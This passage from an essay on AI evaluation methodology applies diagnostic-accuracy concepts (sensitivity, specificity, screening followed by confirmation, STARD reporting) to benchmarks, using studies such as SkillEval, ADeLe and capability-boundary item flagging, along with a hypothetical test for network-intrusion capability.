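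On the real data, average mastery ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.96). This agreement can't confirm that any particular skill is present, because both measures come from the same answers. Anything that distorted those answers would also distort the skill profiles. Models based on Llama 2 ranked above those based on the newer Llama 3 versions, having solved 28.5% of the problems compared with 12% to 16%. Dropping the weakest models may explain part of this. But DINA would also attribute skills to a model that had only memorised the problems.

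Mistakes in the Q-matrix can also lead to wrong diagnoses, as the physics study warns. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the skills needed for 9,523 items from five benchmarks, then used software to merge those skills into 100. To check the resulting Q-matrix, three annotators with engineering degrees reviewed 780 pairings of a skill with an item and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote.

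Arda and colleagues then profiled 3,811 models with a more flexible relative of DINA that gives each skill a level between 0 and 1. Retraining the system from scratch barely changed the profiles (average correlation 0.96). The researchers tested the profiles by using them to predict held-out answers. The area under the ROC curve for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.82 for items on which the system had been trained with other models' answers, and 0.72 for new items.

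Ordinary item response theory, with one ability per model, reached 0.86 on the familiar items. It has an advantage there because it estimates difficulty and discrimination separately for each item, which also prevents it from predicting anything about new items. Still, using a hundred skills predicted answers to familiar questions no better than using a single ability. The profiles may help show where a model is weak, but neither Arda and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested them against performance outside the benchmarks.

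### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts by rating what each task demands. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, each scored from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

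A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success, estimated from items that place no higher demand on any other ability. In the preprint of the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the items used for the natural science scale correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would push the percentage below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. Unlike estimates from item response theory, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

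Differences in how much reasoning benchmarks require help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can "reason". One model in the study scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, another set of maths problems. Its ability was between 4.2 and 4.5 on each of three reasoning scales. A typical GSM8K item requires no more than level 2 on those scales, while a typical hard OlymMATH item requires about 4 and sometimes 5.

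Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models to estimate, from an item's demand levels, whether the model will get it right. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. They also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the items. It matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones.

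Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the area under the ROC curve for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. On new tasks, the area was 0.85. This area is not the percentage of correct predictions. Always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed would be right 71% of the time, but the area would be 0.5.

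All these tests used the benchmarks' own answer keys as the reference standard. They show that ADeLe can forecast whether a model will get a particular question right, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark, which a total score can't do. ADeLe has not identified a condition such as the ability to break into a network, and its 2024 benchmarks contained few tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

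Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark "sensitive" if its items cover a wide range of demands on the ability it is meant to measure, and "specific" if it makes few other demands. These terms have different meanings in diagnostic testing. None of the 20 benchmarks met both standards. MedCalcBench, for example, was designed to test medical calculation but mainly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in the text. This is evidence about content validity, but a benchmark that met both standards could still misclassify many models.

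### Items that weaker models get right

Some items give misleading results whichever method an evaluator uses to combine them. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for such items by locating each item's capability boundary. They rank six models from weakest to strongest on a benchmark and have each model answer every item 20 times. The boundary is the point in the ranking where models start to get the item right. An item with a sharp boundary separates models well at that level, which is what a test with a threshold needs. If weaker models beat stronger ones on an item by more than chance would explain, they flag the item for review.

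| Benchmark | Items flagged with Qwen3 models | With Qwen2.5 models | With models from several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The cut-off should flag at most about 5% of items that behave normally, so chance could account for many of the flags on MATH but not for those on GPQA. The flagged half of GPQA may still include sound questions, because a model that is weaker overall may be better at a particular subject. Hu and colleagues confirmed one fault in each of six benchmarks, including duplicate options and wrong answer keys, but they didn't measure what share of the flagged items are faulty. The flags also depend on the models in the line, as the GSM8K figures show.

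The main test of the method was whether it could pick 100 items that separate models better than the full benchmark does. On average, its selections separated models 17.9% better than those of the best rival method, and they ranked the models almost exactly as the full benchmarks did. However, Hu and colleagues used the same Qwen3 models to choose the items and to test them. When they chose MATH items with other models, the agreement between the two rankings fell from 1 to between 0.72 and 0.75. The method therefore helps to build shorter tests for ranking models, but it diagnoses items rather than models, and its error rates in diagnosing items are unknown.

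### Screening and confirmation

Evaluators can also combine separate tests. Bossuyt and colleagues note that the accuracy gained by adding a second test can be more informative than the accuracy of either test alone. In series, a model counts as positive only if both tests are positive. If the tests' errors are independent, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = Se_1 \times Se_2 \qquad \text{specificity} = 1-(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

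In parallel, one positive result is enough, and the effects are reversed:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2) \qquad \text{specificity} = Sp_1 \times Sp_2$$

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 models can break into a company network. A cheap set of questions has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and an expensive trial on a replica network has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Procedure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Models flagged | Flagged models that have the skill |
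|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | 95% | 70% | 313 | 6% |
| Trial alone | 90% | 98% | 38 | 48% |
| Both, in series | 85.5% | 99.4% | 23 | 74% |
| Both, in parallel | 99.5% | 68.6% | 328 | 6% |

Testing in series makes a positive result much more reliable but misses about three dangerous models. Testing in parallel misses almost none, but it raises more than 300 false alarms. A developer might prefer parallel testing if a miss would be catastrophic and responding to an alarm takes little effort, as with closer monitoring. However, false alarms increase quickly as tests are added. If one positive out of ten independent tests were enough to flag a model, and each test had 95% specificity, the set would clear only 60% of harmless models.

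For most purposes, it makes sense to screen every model with the sensitive test, which is easier to run, and then confirm the positives with the specific one. Starting with the questions rather than the trial doesn't change the error rates in the table, but it reduces the number of trials on the replica network from 1,000 to 313. Since a model that passes the screening normally gets no second test, the screening threshold should be low. A random sample of the models that pass should still go through the trial, to avoid verification bias.

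The benefit depends on the two tests making different errors. If the questions wrongly flag every harmless model that the trial wrongly flags, the screening removes none of the trial's false alarms. The pair then flags about 20 harmless models instead of six, and only 47% of the flagged models have the skill. Two question sets drawn from the same public material are therefore a poor combination.

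Screening can also change the trial's error rates. Models that reach the trial have all scored well on the questions, so the harmless ones are probably harder to tell from the dangerous ones. Evaluators need to measure the trial's specificity on models that passed the screening, rather than on a random selection from the market.

### What a report should state

The STARD checklist from medicine has 30 items, most of which apply to a benchmark with little change. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a paper on a related guideline, picks out several that are specific to accuracy studies, including the intended use of the test, its thresholds, the reference standard and the handling of missing results. A report on an invented cybersecurity benchmark might contain the following:

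| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | Breaks into at least three of ten replica company networks within eight hours, without human help |
| Intended use | Screening, with a trial for every model that tests positive |
| Population | All 60 models that twelve named companies released in one year, from 15 model families |
| Threshold | 60% of questions right, fixed before testing |
| Reference standard | Attempts on the replica networks by all 60 models, whatever they scored |
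| Sensitivity | 18 of 20, or 90% (95% confidence interval 70% to 97%, before allowing for related models) |
| Specificity | 34 of 40, or 85% (71% to 93%, before allowing for related models) |
| Conduct of the test | Prompts, tools and number of attempts; who knew which results; treatment of refusals and crashes; dates of both tests |

STARD covers the interval between the test and the reference standard, which matters for AI because a company may update a hosted model in between. It also covers which other conditions were found in patients without the target condition. For a benchmark, this means reporting how capable the harmless models were. Registering the study in advance would make it harder for a developer to publish only the favourable results.

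A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting, even in medicine. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of only 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items.

Developers may object that such studies are too burdensome when new models appear every month. STARD-AI, a 2025 version of the checklist for AI systems that diagnose patients, has drawn a similar complaint. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of such checklists, notes that STARD-AI's length may be a barrier and that progress in AI may outpace it.

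Some of the cost is avoidable. Arda and colleagues found that 20 answers, with each question chosen based on the earlier answers, predicted a new model's benchmark scores about as well as 100 answers to random questions. ADeLe's predictor for one model trains in four seconds on an ordinary processor, while the language model it was compared with needed 300 hours on a specialised chip. But these savings apply only to the benchmark, and most of the expense of an accuracy study lies in the reference standard, such as a trial on a realistic network, which nobody has found a way to replace with a few well-chosen questions.

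Error rates describe a test in a population of models, so developers don't need to repeat the whole study for every release, just as doctors don't re-validate a blood test for every patient. This weakens the argument about monthly releases. Developers still need to check that new models resemble the ones in the study, by running a few of each month's releases through the reference standard. If a new training method or a leak of the questions changes the results, the old error rates no longer apply. Companies that already run realistic trials before a release could add to the evidence with little extra work by publishing each result next to the model's benchmark score.

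The full requirements are needed only when someone uses a score to decide whether a model has a condition. A team that uses a benchmark to choose between two versions of its own model doesn't need them. If a regulator wants to restrict models above a certain score, the expense of a study is probably small compared with the harm of restricting the wrong models. For some conditions, no adequate reference standard exists, and a report should then give the error rates as "unknown".
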